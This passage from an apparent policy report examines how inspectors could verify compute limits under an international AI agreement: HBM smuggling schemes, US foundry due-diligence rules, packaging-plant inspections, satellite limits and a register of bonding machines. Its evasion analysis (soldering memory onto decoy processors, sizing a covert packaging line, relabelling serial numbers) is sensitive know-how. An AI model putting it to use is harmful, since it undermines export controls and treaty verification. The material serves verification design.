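Public accounts showed that revenue at CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, rose sharply at the start of 2025, just after the controls came into force. This was a clue to the scheme, which SemiAnalysis reported privately in late January and later in public. By September, revenues had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed the scheme had stopped. That is decent evidence that the companies involved had stopped, but Patel and colleagues acknowledged that other companies could have continued elsewhere.

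More recent reporting suggests that some did. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes the same basic method with newer memory. According to the summary in Stan (2026), *HBM smuggling*, packaging firms in several Asian countries attach Samsung and SK Hynix stacks to processors too weak for any data center, and the packages go to China through Hong Kong. Many stacks break when workshops remove them. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

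A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, compared with several hundred dollars a year earlier. At $15 a gigabyte, a 36-gigabyte stack would cost $540 through normal channels. Eight smuggled stacks would cost $32,000, five times what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia pays to make a complete B200. The price suggests smugglers aren't meeting demand, but it also makes even small deliveries very profitable. Demand is unlikely to fade soon, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made HBM.

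Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. TechInsights found SK Hynix memory in Huawei's accelerators, which is compatible with these statements if the memory came through other buyers. How much memory has taken this route is unknown. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that The Information's report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The price in the report comes from one broker. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory in 2026 gives some sense of scale, but it also comes from an outsider.

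Ordinary accounting checks would probably have missed both schemes, because the records could all match. The memory maker shipped the stacks to a real packaging plant, the plant put them into packages, and a customer received the packages. The US rules on direct purchase and direct shipment might have excluded the distributor in the first scheme, but they would not have excluded a smuggler in the second, who runs a chip design firm and could buy the memory directly.

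The qualification file would have been more revealing, because a memory maker that knew the processor's specifications would have had good reason to question an order for HBM that the processor was too weak to use. Inspectors could then have compared the number of packages with the number of working servers that contained them. A lack of warranty claims is another clue, because a product that sells in the hundreds of thousands should produce some, but buyers who take it apart for its memory probably won't file any. After a seizure, inspectors could use lot numbers on the recovered stacks to trace them to the first buyer.

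AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn chipmakers and packaging firms about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove. It also supports rewards for whistleblowers, which a bill in Congress would fund from penalties. Workers at a packaging plant may well notice a strange product before any auditor does.

### The US due-diligence rule for foundries

The closest existing model for checking customers applies to logic chips. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion. Before then, foundries relied largely on customers' own statements about a chip's performance.

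BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. Any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process now counts as a restricted data-center chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. It is enough if the designer is a company that the US government has approved or authorized. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia and Apple. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging and test companies can do so. They estimate the number for each die with a simple formula:

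approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter for the process × die area

BIS chose this measure partly because contracts can prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file. Even with the file, a foundry may be unable to tell how fast the chip will be, but it always knows the die's size and the process used to make it.

Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan and certain other countries that have not yet gone through full approval. Foundries must report each designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold every quarter. They must also complete a form about the designer. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a customer who seems to be paying too much.

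BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because there are few of them and many chip designers. A similar rule for memory would be easier to administer in one way, because there are even fewer memory makers than foundries. The memory maker would presume that any HBM order was for a restricted accelerator until the buyer named the processor, the packaging plant and the expected sales.

But the rule would need changes, because a package that combines HBM with a weak processor would pass its transistor test. A 100-square-millimeter die with 30 million transistors per square millimeter counts as 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the 30-billion limit, which applies with or without HBM. BIS treats HBM as a warning sign only above that limit, by allowing packages without it to contain up to 35 billion transistors from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. For memory monitoring, the suspicious packages are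 those with a lot of HBM and very few transistors. Foundries also don't have to file these reports on approved designers, who buy most of the world's HBM, so a treaty that copied this exemption would leave most of the memory out of its records.

Approval of a packaging house is also weaker evidence than a count. The approved companies include ASE, whose subsidiary SPIL packaged the memory and cheap processors in the early 2025 scheme, according to Patel and colleagues. They describe the scheme as technically allowed at the time.

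Enforcement has been uncertain because the worldwide license requirement behind the rule first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) says the due-diligence rule remains in effect. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee agreed that foundries appear to be following the rule, but asked BIS to remove the ambiguity before one of them decides to stop. The temporary arrangement for authorized designers was due to change in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31.

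CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the two rules, which rely heavily on companies' own reports. AI Frontiers notes that the White House requested $303 million for the agency, a 60 percent increase. A treaty inspectorate would need its own staff to visit customers, because even a well-designed form won't catch those who lie convincingly.

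### Trade secrets, competition law and control of the data

Customers may object to sharing these records more strongly than the memory makers do. A competitor could learn from a delivery schedule how many accelerators Nvidia plans to build and when, and a qualification file can reveal a processor that its designer hasn't announced. Contracts that keep such information secret would need an exception for the inspectorate, and governments would probably have to create that exception by law. Inspectors wouldn't need to see prices if an independent auditor confirmed that the makers' revenue matched their declared deliveries.

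Competition law is a more awkward problem because there are only three sellers. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States. If the memory makers saw each other's volumes every month, they could limit production together without meeting. Publishing only the industry total would not fully solve this, because each company could subtract its own sales to learn the combined sales of the other two, and public statements about HBM revenue would help it separate them. The inspectorate should keep even the totals confidential for several quarters, or publish them only as a broad range.

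The governments that hold the data have their own interests. Export filings and foundry reports go to BIS, and US law generally keeps export-license information confidential unless the government decides that release is in the national interest. Samsung's and SK Hynix's records are in South Korea, whose government would have to weigh the agreement against the commercial interests of two of its largest companies. Chinese customers were very important to Samsung in 2024, when it was struggling to sell HBM to Nvidia. If either government could review the records before inspectors did, it could delay or edit them, and China would have reason to suspect that it had. Memory makers should therefore send their declarations to the inspectorate and their own governments at the same time, and keep the original records where inspectors can compare them with both copies.

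## Inspecting packaging plants and watching them from outside

Inspectors can use delivery records to find the packaging plants that memory makers supply openly, but they still have to check what those plants do with the memory and look for plants that no memory maker has listed. The case for concentrating on packaging is that it has few large sites, its product is easy to count, and the plant is only a step away from the finished accelerator. Packaging plants are therefore easier to inspect than logic fabs, though these advantages matter mostly once inspectors are inside. The plants are also harder to find than logic fabs, because packaging needs no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, uses less power and can move into an existing building.

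### Size, power and water

TSMC's newest packaging site, at Chiayi in southern Taiwan, would be hard to miss. FTV News' *TSMC's Advanced Packaging Plant No. 7 in Chiayi* (2026) describes huge factories towering over sugarcane fields near the high-speed rail station, with 6,000 to 8,000 people working on the site every day. The first two plants have a total of 110,000 square meters of cleanroom. TSMC planned to start building in May 2024, and the county government expected production by 2028 (Taipei Times, 2024). But both plants began mass production in June 2026, according to *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (Tsai and Wu, 2026). Inspectors who planned visits around the 2028 date could have arrived long after the plants shipped their first accelerators.

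The table compares Chiayi with two other TSMC projects. Most of the figures come from planning reviews that Taiwan holds before construction, including the reviews of Chiayi's second phase (Taipei Times, 2026) and Baoshan (Taipei Times, 2021).

| TSMC project | Kind of plant | Land | Jobs | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiayi, first two plants | Packaging | 12 hectares | 2,500–3,000 | About two years to mass production |
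| Chiayi, second phase (three plants) | Packaging | About 89 hectares | About 3,500 | 2026 to 2031 |
| Baoshan, Hsinchu | 2nm logic | About 90 hectares | 2,500 | 60 months |
| New Tainan fab | Not stated | 15.5 hectares | 1,400 | 2026 to 2028 |

Packaging plants and logic fabs overlap in area, jobs and construction time. *TSMC plans new Tainan fab by 2028* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that TSMC's planning documents gave the new plant's area, jobs and completion date but not its process. TSMC calls it a fab, but the same figures would fit a packaging plant. TSMC's 3nm project in Tainan was due to take two to three years from the start of building to mass production, as 凌 reported, which is about as long as the Chiayi packaging plant took.

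Electricity use should be a better clue. It can help confirm that a known packaging plant has shut down, but it can't pick out a packaging plant from a region full of industry. The third fab that TSMC planned in Kaohsiung has an estimated peak demand of 210 megawatts and would use about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Taiwan News. That averages 205 megawatts, so the planners expected an almost constant load. A packaging plant has no EUV machines and far fewer process steps, so it should need much less power, which makes it look more like other factories.

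Water use and wastewater are poor guides to a packaging plant's output. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) covers TSMC's packaging plant at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, which has 17 percent of its science park's water allocation and recycles 86 percent of its process water. If the plant recycled 90 percent, it could increase production by almost 40 percent without drawing any more water for the process. An outside laboratory tests the wastewater twice a year for copper and for TMAH, a chemical used in patterning wafers, and neither showed a clear trend between 2017 and 2024. However, the plant's total water use did rise as its capacity grew.

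Watching deliveries from the road would be almost useless. A plant that processed 40,000 wafers a month, each carrying 16 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, would need about 5.1 million memory stacks. Without their trays, these would weigh little more than a ton, so one delivery van could carry a month's supply for one of the largest packaging plants in the world.

### The display factory in Tainan

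In August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy a factory in Tainan from Innolux, a Taiwanese maker of flat-panel displays, for NT$17.14 billion (about $530 million). The price included the buildings and manufacturing facilities, and TSMC didn't say what kind of packaging it planned to do there, Taipei Times (2024) reported. The plant is for CoWoS, and suppliers expected TSMC to begin installing machines in April 2025 and finish around the end of the year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cites a local press report that small-scale production would start by the end of 2025. If TSMC kept to that schedule, it went from buying the factory to packaging its first chips there in about 16 months, compared with roughly 25 months at Chiayi.

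The converted plant is also very large. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a hardware blog post, puts its expected capacity at more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts TSMC's total at 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of that year, and the Taiwanese press estimates run up to 140,000. Even if the total reaches 140,000, the former display factory would have more than a quarter of TSMC's capacity. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reports that TSMC also plans a second CoWoS plant at the site.

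This is strong evidence that inspectors could not find packaging capacity by looking for new buildings. Micron and the packaging house ASE were also looking for old display plants like Innolux's, according to TweakTown's *TSMC, Micron, ASE seek deals to convert old display plants*. In August 2026 TSMC was reportedly negotiating with AUO, another Taiwanese display maker, for two more. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) explains that packaging companies want such plants because the buildings already have large cleanrooms and plenty of power.

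The Tainan case is weaker evidence about secrecy, because TSMC wasn't trying to hide anything. It announced the purchase in a stock exchange filing, and its suppliers told reporters when the machines would arrive. A government building a secret line wouldn't file anything, though it might struggle to keep its suppliers quiet. The government would also probably take longer than TSMC, which had trained staff and could openly buy the machines it needed.

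TSMC needed about eight months after the purchase to bring in the first machines and about eight more to install them, so inspecting cleanrooms twice a year could be a fairly cheap countermeasure. If the agreement required parties to declare every large cleanroom, including those in closed display factories, inspectors on that schedule would probably see the machines before they produced much. China would have the longest list because it has more display factories than any other country.

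### What satellites can and can't see

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across. This is more than enough to follow construction at a site like Chiayi. Infrared images show heat, so they can help establish whether a plant is running. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images may not distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings, even though data centers have unusually prominent cooling equipment. A packaging plant has no feature as easy to recognize.

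Chiayi also shows how little an image reveals about the work inside. In March 2024, officials said the first two plants would do CoWoS packaging. A year later, according to a press report summarized by TrendForce (2025), the priority was SoIC, a TSMC process that stacks logic dies directly on top of each other. The change greatly affected how many accelerators the site could finish, but overhead images would have shown the same buildings going up.

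| Question | From outside | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone building a large plant? | Yes, unless it is underground or in an existing building | Yes |
| Is the plant running? | Usually, from heat and electricity | Yes |
| Does it make logic, packages or displays? | Rarely | Yes, from the machines |
| Which packaging process does it use? | No | Yes |
| How much could it produce? | A very loose limit, from floor area | A much tighter limit, from the number of machines |
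| How much did it produce? | No | Yes, from counts and records |

Inspectors can identify logic fabs more easily than packaging plants. Wasil and colleagues point out that anyone who finds EUV machines in a building has a good idea of what chips the plant can make. No single packaging machine is as revealing, since bonders and molding presses are also used for ordinary packaging. Inspectors could also use a particle counter to measure dust in the cleanroom. Packaging plants can tolerate more dust than logic fabs because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the transistors on a logic die. But a dirtier cleanroom only suggests that the plant doesn't make advanced logic, and doesn't establish that it makes accelerators.

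### An inspection from the loading dock to the exit

Chemical weapons inspectors start with a tour of the plant, then agree on an inspection plan, examine the equipment and review the records. Packaging inspectors could work in much the same order, but before the tour the plant should give them a list of everything in stock at a stated hour, so that nobody can adjust the list after seeing what the inspectors count. This example uses a plant the size of the converted one in Tainan, with 40,000 wafers a month.

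On the tour, inspectors compare every room with the floor plan, including rooms that the plant describes as empty. They also count the machines that place dies on interposers. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on estimates of its output, and the number of die-placing machines would set a similar limit for a packaging plant. If the plant has enough of these machines for 60,000 wafers a month but declares 40,000, it needs to explain the difference.

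At the loading dock, inspectors match each lot of memory stacks with the memory maker's shipping record. They open a few trays at random, count the stacks, and seal the other trays. The IAEA's seals each have a unique identifier and show signs of tampering. When the production line needs more memory, staff can break a seal in front of a camera and log its number, so no inspector has to be present. Logic dies usually arrive uncut, on wafers. Inspectors count the wafers and ask for each wafer's test map, which marks the working dies.

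The number of interposer wafers is the best measure of how many packages the plant starts. Wafers move around a plant in sealed carriers that hold 25 each, so 40,000 wafers a month fill 1,600 carriers, or about 53 a day. A camera at the entrance to the die-placing area could record the label on every carrier. A second camera, above the machines, could record how many of the 16 places on each wafer the plant fills, which would expose a plant that falsely claimed to have left places empty.

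The unfinished packages are harder to count. With eight weeks of work in progress, the plant would have about 74,000 wafers on its lines, in nearly 3,000 carriers. Inspectors could pick 300 carriers at random and check their contents. But ten carriers hold enough wafers for a cluster of 4,000 Blackwells. If only those ten were suspicious, the sample would include at least one of them about 65 percent of the time. The camera at the entrance is more useful because it records every carrier. The random check would mainly show whether someone has been falsifying what the camera records.

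Finished packages leave through a few exits. Inspectors record their serial numbers, seal the shipping boxes, and send the numbers ahead to the accelerators' next destination. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that joint monitoring of data center entrances and exits could be ready in less than two years, using ordinary fences and cameras. The same equipment would work at a packaging plant, but the monitoring would need to be more thorough because a finished accelerator package is much smaller than a server. Failed packages go into a sealed store until inspectors can watch the plant destroy them.

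Inspectors can use X-rays to check that packages match their declarations. An image from above shows the number of logic dies and memory stacks without damaging the package, and one taken at an angle can show the layers in each stack. If one package in a hundred differed from its declaration, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample should cover every product that leaves the plant, especially those declared to contain no high-bandwidth memory, because a false product name would be the simplest way to get accelerators past the count. An X-ray can't show whether a chip works or how fast it is, so inspectors would also have to run a few packages and cut others open. The images would reveal a designer's layout, which is a good reason to keep them at the plant.

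Packaging takes at least six weeks, so a monthly visit would normally find every package on the line at least once. Monthly visits to TSMC's ten packaging facilities alone would total 120 a year, while New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year. It would probably be simpler to station inspectors permanently at the largest plants, as the earlier START I treaty did at certain missile facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive data centers could rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access, and packaging plants could have the same option.

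Packaging companies already admit some outsiders. In May 2025 a certification company based in Guangzhou spent three days at TSMC's Longtan plant for the water audit. Its auditors saw the wastewater plant, the chemical warehouse and the hazardous waste store, and interviewed employees. TSMC evidently has procedures for letting a mainland Chinese firm audit part of a packaging plant. This is only a modest precedent, because the auditors weren't there to count chips and the public had eight weeks' notice.

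### How long the list will stay short

The Taiwanese press estimates the combined CoWoS-class capacity of packaging houses, including Amkor, ASE and SPIL, at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, which is more than TSMC itself had at the end of 2024. All three are established companies with much to lose from a violation, so the bigger problem for inspectors is the number of buildings. The companies also package huge quantities of ordinary chips, so inspectors would have to check that a line declared for phone chips wasn't doing CoWoS-class work.

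Intel's main alternative, EMIB, joins dies with small silicon bridges set into the package's substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Capacity in wafers therefore means little for Intel, and inspectors who counted only interposer wafers would miss its packages. They would have to count substrates or finished packages instead. Samsung's I-Cube is closer to CoWoS and has a silicon interposer in its standard version, so counting interposer wafers would work there. But Samsung also makes memory, so its packaging and memory records wouldn't be independent.

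Panel-level packaging, in which plants build packages on square panels instead of round wafers, will be a larger change. TSMC's version, CoPoS, will start with panels of 310 by 310 millimeters. Each has only 36 percent more area than a 12-inch wafer, but rectangular packages fit on it with much less waste. TrendForce reports a projection that the number of packages per carrier will rise from four, for packages much larger than Blackwell's, to between nine and twelve. TSMC expects to validate equipment in 2026 and run small trials in 2027, with mass production between late 2028 and 2029.

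Panels create two problems for inspectors. A count of "packaging wafers" will no longer mean much, so declarations should list how many packages each carrier can hold. Display makers could also enter packaging, since they already know how to process large sheets of glass. AUO has approved spending on pilot lines for the glass parts of such packages, and may work with TSMC on the packaging itself. If AUO and other display makers succeed, inspectors will have to deal with an industry that has many large factories and no history of making AI chips.

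The list of sites that package leading accelerators will probably stay manageable until at least 2028. TSMC is adding most of its new capacity at existing campuses such as Chiayi, where its next three plants will stand beside the first two. After that, the length of the list will depend on how many display factories convert to packaging. Even then, a well-funded inspectorate could handle a few dozen declared sites. Checking the much larger number of buildings that could become packaging sites within a year or two would be harder.

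### How small a secret line could be

A much smaller packaging plant than the one in Tainan could supply a hidden AI cluster. The table's figures are based on 16 Blackwells per wafer, a 95 percent yield, and production spread over a year.

| Secret output in a year | Packaging wafers | Wafers per month | Memory stacks used | Time the Tainan plant would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 Blackwells (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | About 260 | 22 | About 34,000 | 5 hours |
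| 40,000 Blackwells (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | About 2,600 | 220 | About 340,000 | 2 days |

The last column compares only the number of wafers, since each package would still take weeks to pass through the plant. If Chiayi's 110,000 square meters of cleanroom could handle 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month, 220 wafers a month would need roughly 600 square meters at the same ratio. The real line would have to be larger, because even a tiny output requires at least one machine for every step, and some steps need spares. Two thousand square meters, about the size of a supermarket, seems a reasonable guess for either row of the table.

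Such a line would be very difficult to find from outside. Even if the Chiayi plants used 210 megawatts, as much as the Kaohsiung logic fab, a secret line with the same power per square meter would draw less than 4 megawatts. The 210 megawatt figure is almost certainly too high. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The secret line could be smaller and use less power than the data center it supplied, so their argument that a covert fab would always be easier to find than its data center is probably wrong for packaging, though it may be true of logic fabs.

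A covert plant with 2,000 square meters of cleanroom would also need fewer people. At Chiayi's ratio of staff to cleanroom space, it would employ about 45, although a line that ran around the clock with its own engineers might need a hundred or more. A staff that small could reduce the risk of whistleblowers, since Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organization small as a way to avoid them. But the plant would have to recruit people with experience in CoWoS-class packaging, most of whom work for a handful of companies. Their former colleagues might notice if several of them left for the same unexplained job.

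It is better to look for such a line by tracking its machines, and by tracking its memory through the memory makers' records. The stacks for 4,000 Blackwells contain only about 7 kilograms of silicon, so they would be easy to smuggle. But a new team would probably waste a lot of memory while it learned the process. At a yield of 50 percent, 4,000 accelerators would use 64,000 stacks, nearly twice as many as at an experienced plant.

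## Tracking stacking and packaging machines

A secret packaging line could fit into a building the size of a supermarket, but it would still need machines to place the dies. A party that made its own memory would also need machines to stack it. These machines are easier to trace than the memory, because few companies build them and each costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Inspectors could therefore keep a register of the machines alongside their counts of wafers and stacks.

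### The machines and their makers

| Step | Well-known makers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias (TSVs) | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Image sensors, interposers |
| Filling the vias with copper | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Wiring in most advanced chips |
| Bonding wafers to temporary carriers | EV Group, SUSS, Tokyo Electron | Other chips with very thin wafers |
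| Thinning wafers | Disco | Nearly all chips |
| Thermocompression bonding | Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics | Processors, though some models are made for HBM |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, ASMPT, Applied Materials | Stacked logic, image sensors |
| Inspection | KLA, Camtek, Onto | Nearly all chips |
| Memory testing | Advantest, Teradyne | All DRAM |

None of these steps is unique to HBM. Thermocompression bonding, in which a machine presses each die into place while heating it, comes closest to being unique, because several companies sell bonders designed for HBM. Hanmi, a South Korean company, took 71.2 percent of the revenue from such bonders in the first three quarters of 2025. SEMES had 13.1 percent, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6 percent each. These are TechInsights estimates that Hanmi itself publicized, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71%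 Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025).

Four companies' sales records would therefore cover about 95 percent of the market by value. But SEMES is a Samsung subsidiary, so its reports wouldn't be an independent check on Samsung's memory plants.

The list of makers is also growing. Hanwha Semitech, another South Korean company, began with machines that mount chips on circuit boards and added a thermocompression bonder in 2025, according to its profile at SEMI, the industry association. It already supplies SK Hynix. When Hanwha and Hanmi got into a patent dispute, SK Hynix reportedly ordered bonders for HBM4 from ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Other companies that make ordinary bonders could probably enter the market too.

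The register should also include hybrid bonders, which join copper directly to copper. Besi, a Dutch company, leads this market. Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes a machine that the two companies developed together. TrendForce lists SEMES and LG Electronics among the companies developing their own hybrid bonders.

Memory makers have put off the switch to hybrid bonding. Some experts had expected HBM4 to require it, but JEDEC relaxed the height limit to 775 micrometers, which let makers keep using thermocompression (Evertiq, 2025). ASMPT has since used thermocompression to build a sixteen-die sample within that height, according to a company white paper by Eitan, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*. But SK Hynix is already preparing for its planned switch, according to *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM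 packaging race* (Yu, 2026). A register that listed only today's HBM bonders would gradually become less useful as makers switch.

Inspectors also can't determine a bonder's use from its model name. ASMPT sells one family of bonders for both processors and stacked memory, so a plant could declare one of these machines for packaging processors and secretly use it to stack DRAM as well.

### How a register would work

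Each maker would report every bonder it finished, giving its serial number, model, number of bonding heads, buyer and destination. The buyer would confirm delivery. The maker's engineers would normally help install a machine this complicated, and an inspector could join them to record its position and photograph its main parts. The owner would then report any move, sale, major repair or scrapping in advance, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the machine was still there.

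The duty to report moves should be stricter than in US export law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, moving a machine from a warehouse to its originally intended plant doesn't count as a transfer, but that is the most important move for a register to record. Each entry should also name the building, not just the company. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, Chinese chipmakers have placed advanced production lines next to ordinary ones and connected them with "wafer bridges", so a machine in one building can serve a line in another.

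As with memory stacks, a printed serial number isn't enough to identify a machine. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026) describes a recent case involving smuggled Nvidia servers, in which someone used a hair dryer to remove the serial-number labels and stick them back on. Inspectors should instead record the electronic identities of the controller and the bonding heads. Swapping all of these between two machines would be much harder than moving a label, and would probably leave traces in the maker's service records.

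Software logs could show how much each machine was used. Applied Materials advertises software for its hybrid bonder that can trace individual dies, which suggests that logging every placement is practical. Inspectors could compare the log with the number of dies the plant declared. Since the owner could edit the log, the machine should sign each entry with a cryptographic key that the owner can't access. A bonder that placed 500 dies an hour would place about 12,000 a day, so inspectors would need only daily totals and a few detailed samples.

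Spare-part orders provide a rougher check on how many bonders a plant runs. The heaters in the bonding heads warm up and cool down with each die, and the tips that hold the dies wear out, so plants need replacements. A plant that declared ten bonders but ordered parts for twenty would have to explain the difference. A plant could still evade this check by stockpiling parts before the agreement or buying copies.

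License keys would be a stronger tool. The December 2024 US rule places the same controls on a software key as on the machine it unlocks, and this applies to renewals even if the original sale needed no license. Under a treaty, bonders could require a new key every six months, which the bonder's manufacturer would issue only after an inspector had confirmed the machine's location. Memory makers would worry about a late key stopping production, and a capable state might remove the lock, so keys would work better for prompting regular reports than for shutting machines down.

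Rhodium Group describes a US bet that Chinese yields will fall to critically low levels if foreign engineers stop maintaining the most complex machines. But those engineers are the outsiders most likely to notice a missing bonder. For a party to the agreement, it would be better to continue service visits and require the engineers to report what they find. Cutting off service makes more sense as a penalty for refusing inspections.

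### How many stacks one bonder can make

The number of bonders sets a limit on how much memory a plant can stack:

stacks per year = bonders × placements per hour × operating hours × yield ÷ dies per stack

According to an older SemiAnalysis article, an advanced thermocompression bonder handles 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million. The rate varies with the process. Some plants bond each die fully before adding the next, while others tack the dies in place and then bond the whole stack in a separate machine. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2018) reported that tacking could raise a machine's rate from 1,700 to 3,500 units an hour for four-die stacks.

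The table is for one bonder that runs 7,000 hours a year, about 80 percent of the time. It assumes that each stack has twelve DRAM dies, that 90 percent of stacks work, and that each unit in the 2018 figures is one placement. The last column is for 34,000 stacks, enough for a hidden cluster of 4,000 Blackwells.

| Placements per hour | Stacks per year | Time to make 34,000 stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 262,500 | 47 days |
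| 1,000 | 525,000 | 24 days |
| 1,700 | 892,500 | 14 days |
| 3,500 | 1,837,500 | 7 days |

Even at the slowest rate, one unregistered bonder could stack enough memory for that cluster in under seven weeks. A party could therefore violate the limit even if the register were 99 percent complete, though the party would also need DRAM dies with TSVs.

Inspectors can use the formula to calculate the most extra memory a declared plant could make. Plant A, the memory plant in the sample declaration, made 99,000 good stacks in March, or about 1.19 million a year. At 500 placements an hour, it would need at least five bonders, and five could make 1.31 million stacks a year. The difference is about 125,000 stacks, enough for nearly 15,000 Blackwells. If inspectors found eight bonders, the difference would grow to 912,000 stacks, enough for about 108,000 Blackwells. Even a plant with no spare machines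 could make enough undeclared memory for a cluster, so inspectors also have to check placement logs and die counts.

Market figures suggest that these theoretical limits are very loose. Hanmi's bonder revenue of $247.7 million, at a 71.2 percent share, implies a market of about $348 million in the first nine months of 2025. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.25 million each, that would buy about 280 bonders, which could make 73 million stacks a year even at 500 placements an hour. The entire HBM market in 2025 was worth about $35 billion, or roughly 65 million stacks of 36 gigabytes at $15 a gigabyte. The bonders bought in those nine months could therefore have stacked the whole year's HBM without the makers' existing machines. If new bonders cost twice as much, the smaller number bought could still have stacked more than half of the year's HBM.

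Makers buy machines ahead of demand, which may explain part of this, but bonders probably also work much more slowly on real HBM than the quoted rates suggest. Inspectors should therefore use a measured rate for each model and process. A plant could slow its machines during a visit, so the maker's acceptance tests would be a better source than timing the machines on site. Inspectors would also have to watch for changes in process. Eitan notes that SK Hynix's method, which melts all the solder at once, is faster than bonding each die through a film, so a plant that changed methods could raise its output without buying more bonders.

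The limit is much weaker for packaging. A Blackwell needs only ten placements, for two logic dies and eight stacks. One machine placing 500 parts an hour could handle the parts for 4,000 working Blackwells in about 84 hours. Counting die-placing machines can help inspectors judge a plant the size of TSMC's in Tainan, but it can't rule out a small secret line.

### What US export controls cover

Governments already define these machines in their export controls, and those definitions are an obvious starting point for a register. The December 2024 rule requires a license to send two kinds of TSV machine to China. One etches the vias, and the other removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose them. The etching category covers machines designed for vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with less than 2 percent variation across the wafer and an etching speed above 7 micrometers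 a minute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the last two figures because high-volume production depends on them, but a secret line could do without them. A machine that etches 7 micrometers a minute takes just over seven minutes to etch a 50-micrometer via, while one that etches 6 takes a little over eight and falls outside the definition. A register should cover any machine that can etch such vias, whatever its speed. It would also help detect ordinary DRAM plants converting to HBM, because an order for TSV etchers from such a plant could be an early sign.

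Controls on bonders are much lighter. AI Frontiers notes that the 2024 controls don't target hybrid bonding, and recommends adding it, along with tools for checking the alignment of stacked dies and for cutting dies apart with plasma. The rule mentions bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits", but that is an older term for circuits that combine separate components on one base. Another entry, for machines that make several bonds in one operation, might cover thermocompression bonders. Machines under both entries can normally be exported to China without a license, as can machines for processing very thin wafers. The entry for chip testers explicitly excludes those designed for memory.

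The rule is stricter for sixteen Chinese organizations with close ties to Huawei or SMIC. They include XMC, which is developing HBM, but CXMT isn't one of them. The US also claims authority over many foreign-made machines sent to these organizations, including those in the lighter category. Slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security list the countries that get a less strict version of the rule, including Japan, the Netherlands, Austria (where EV Group is based) and Germany (where SUSS is based). South Korea isn't on the slides' list, but the text of the rule appears to require licenses for shipments from there to the sixteen organizations only for a narrower group of machines that doesn't include bonders. If so, Hanmi could ship a bonder from South Korea to XMC without a US license under this provision, but ASMPT would need one to ship from Singapore.

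Congress may tighten the controls soon. The MATCH Act would ban the sale and servicing of the most important chipmaking machines throughout China and further restrict every plant run by CXMT, Huawei and three other companies, according to its sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on December 5 that lawmakers were trying to add it to the annual defense bill and vote before the end of the year. The act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

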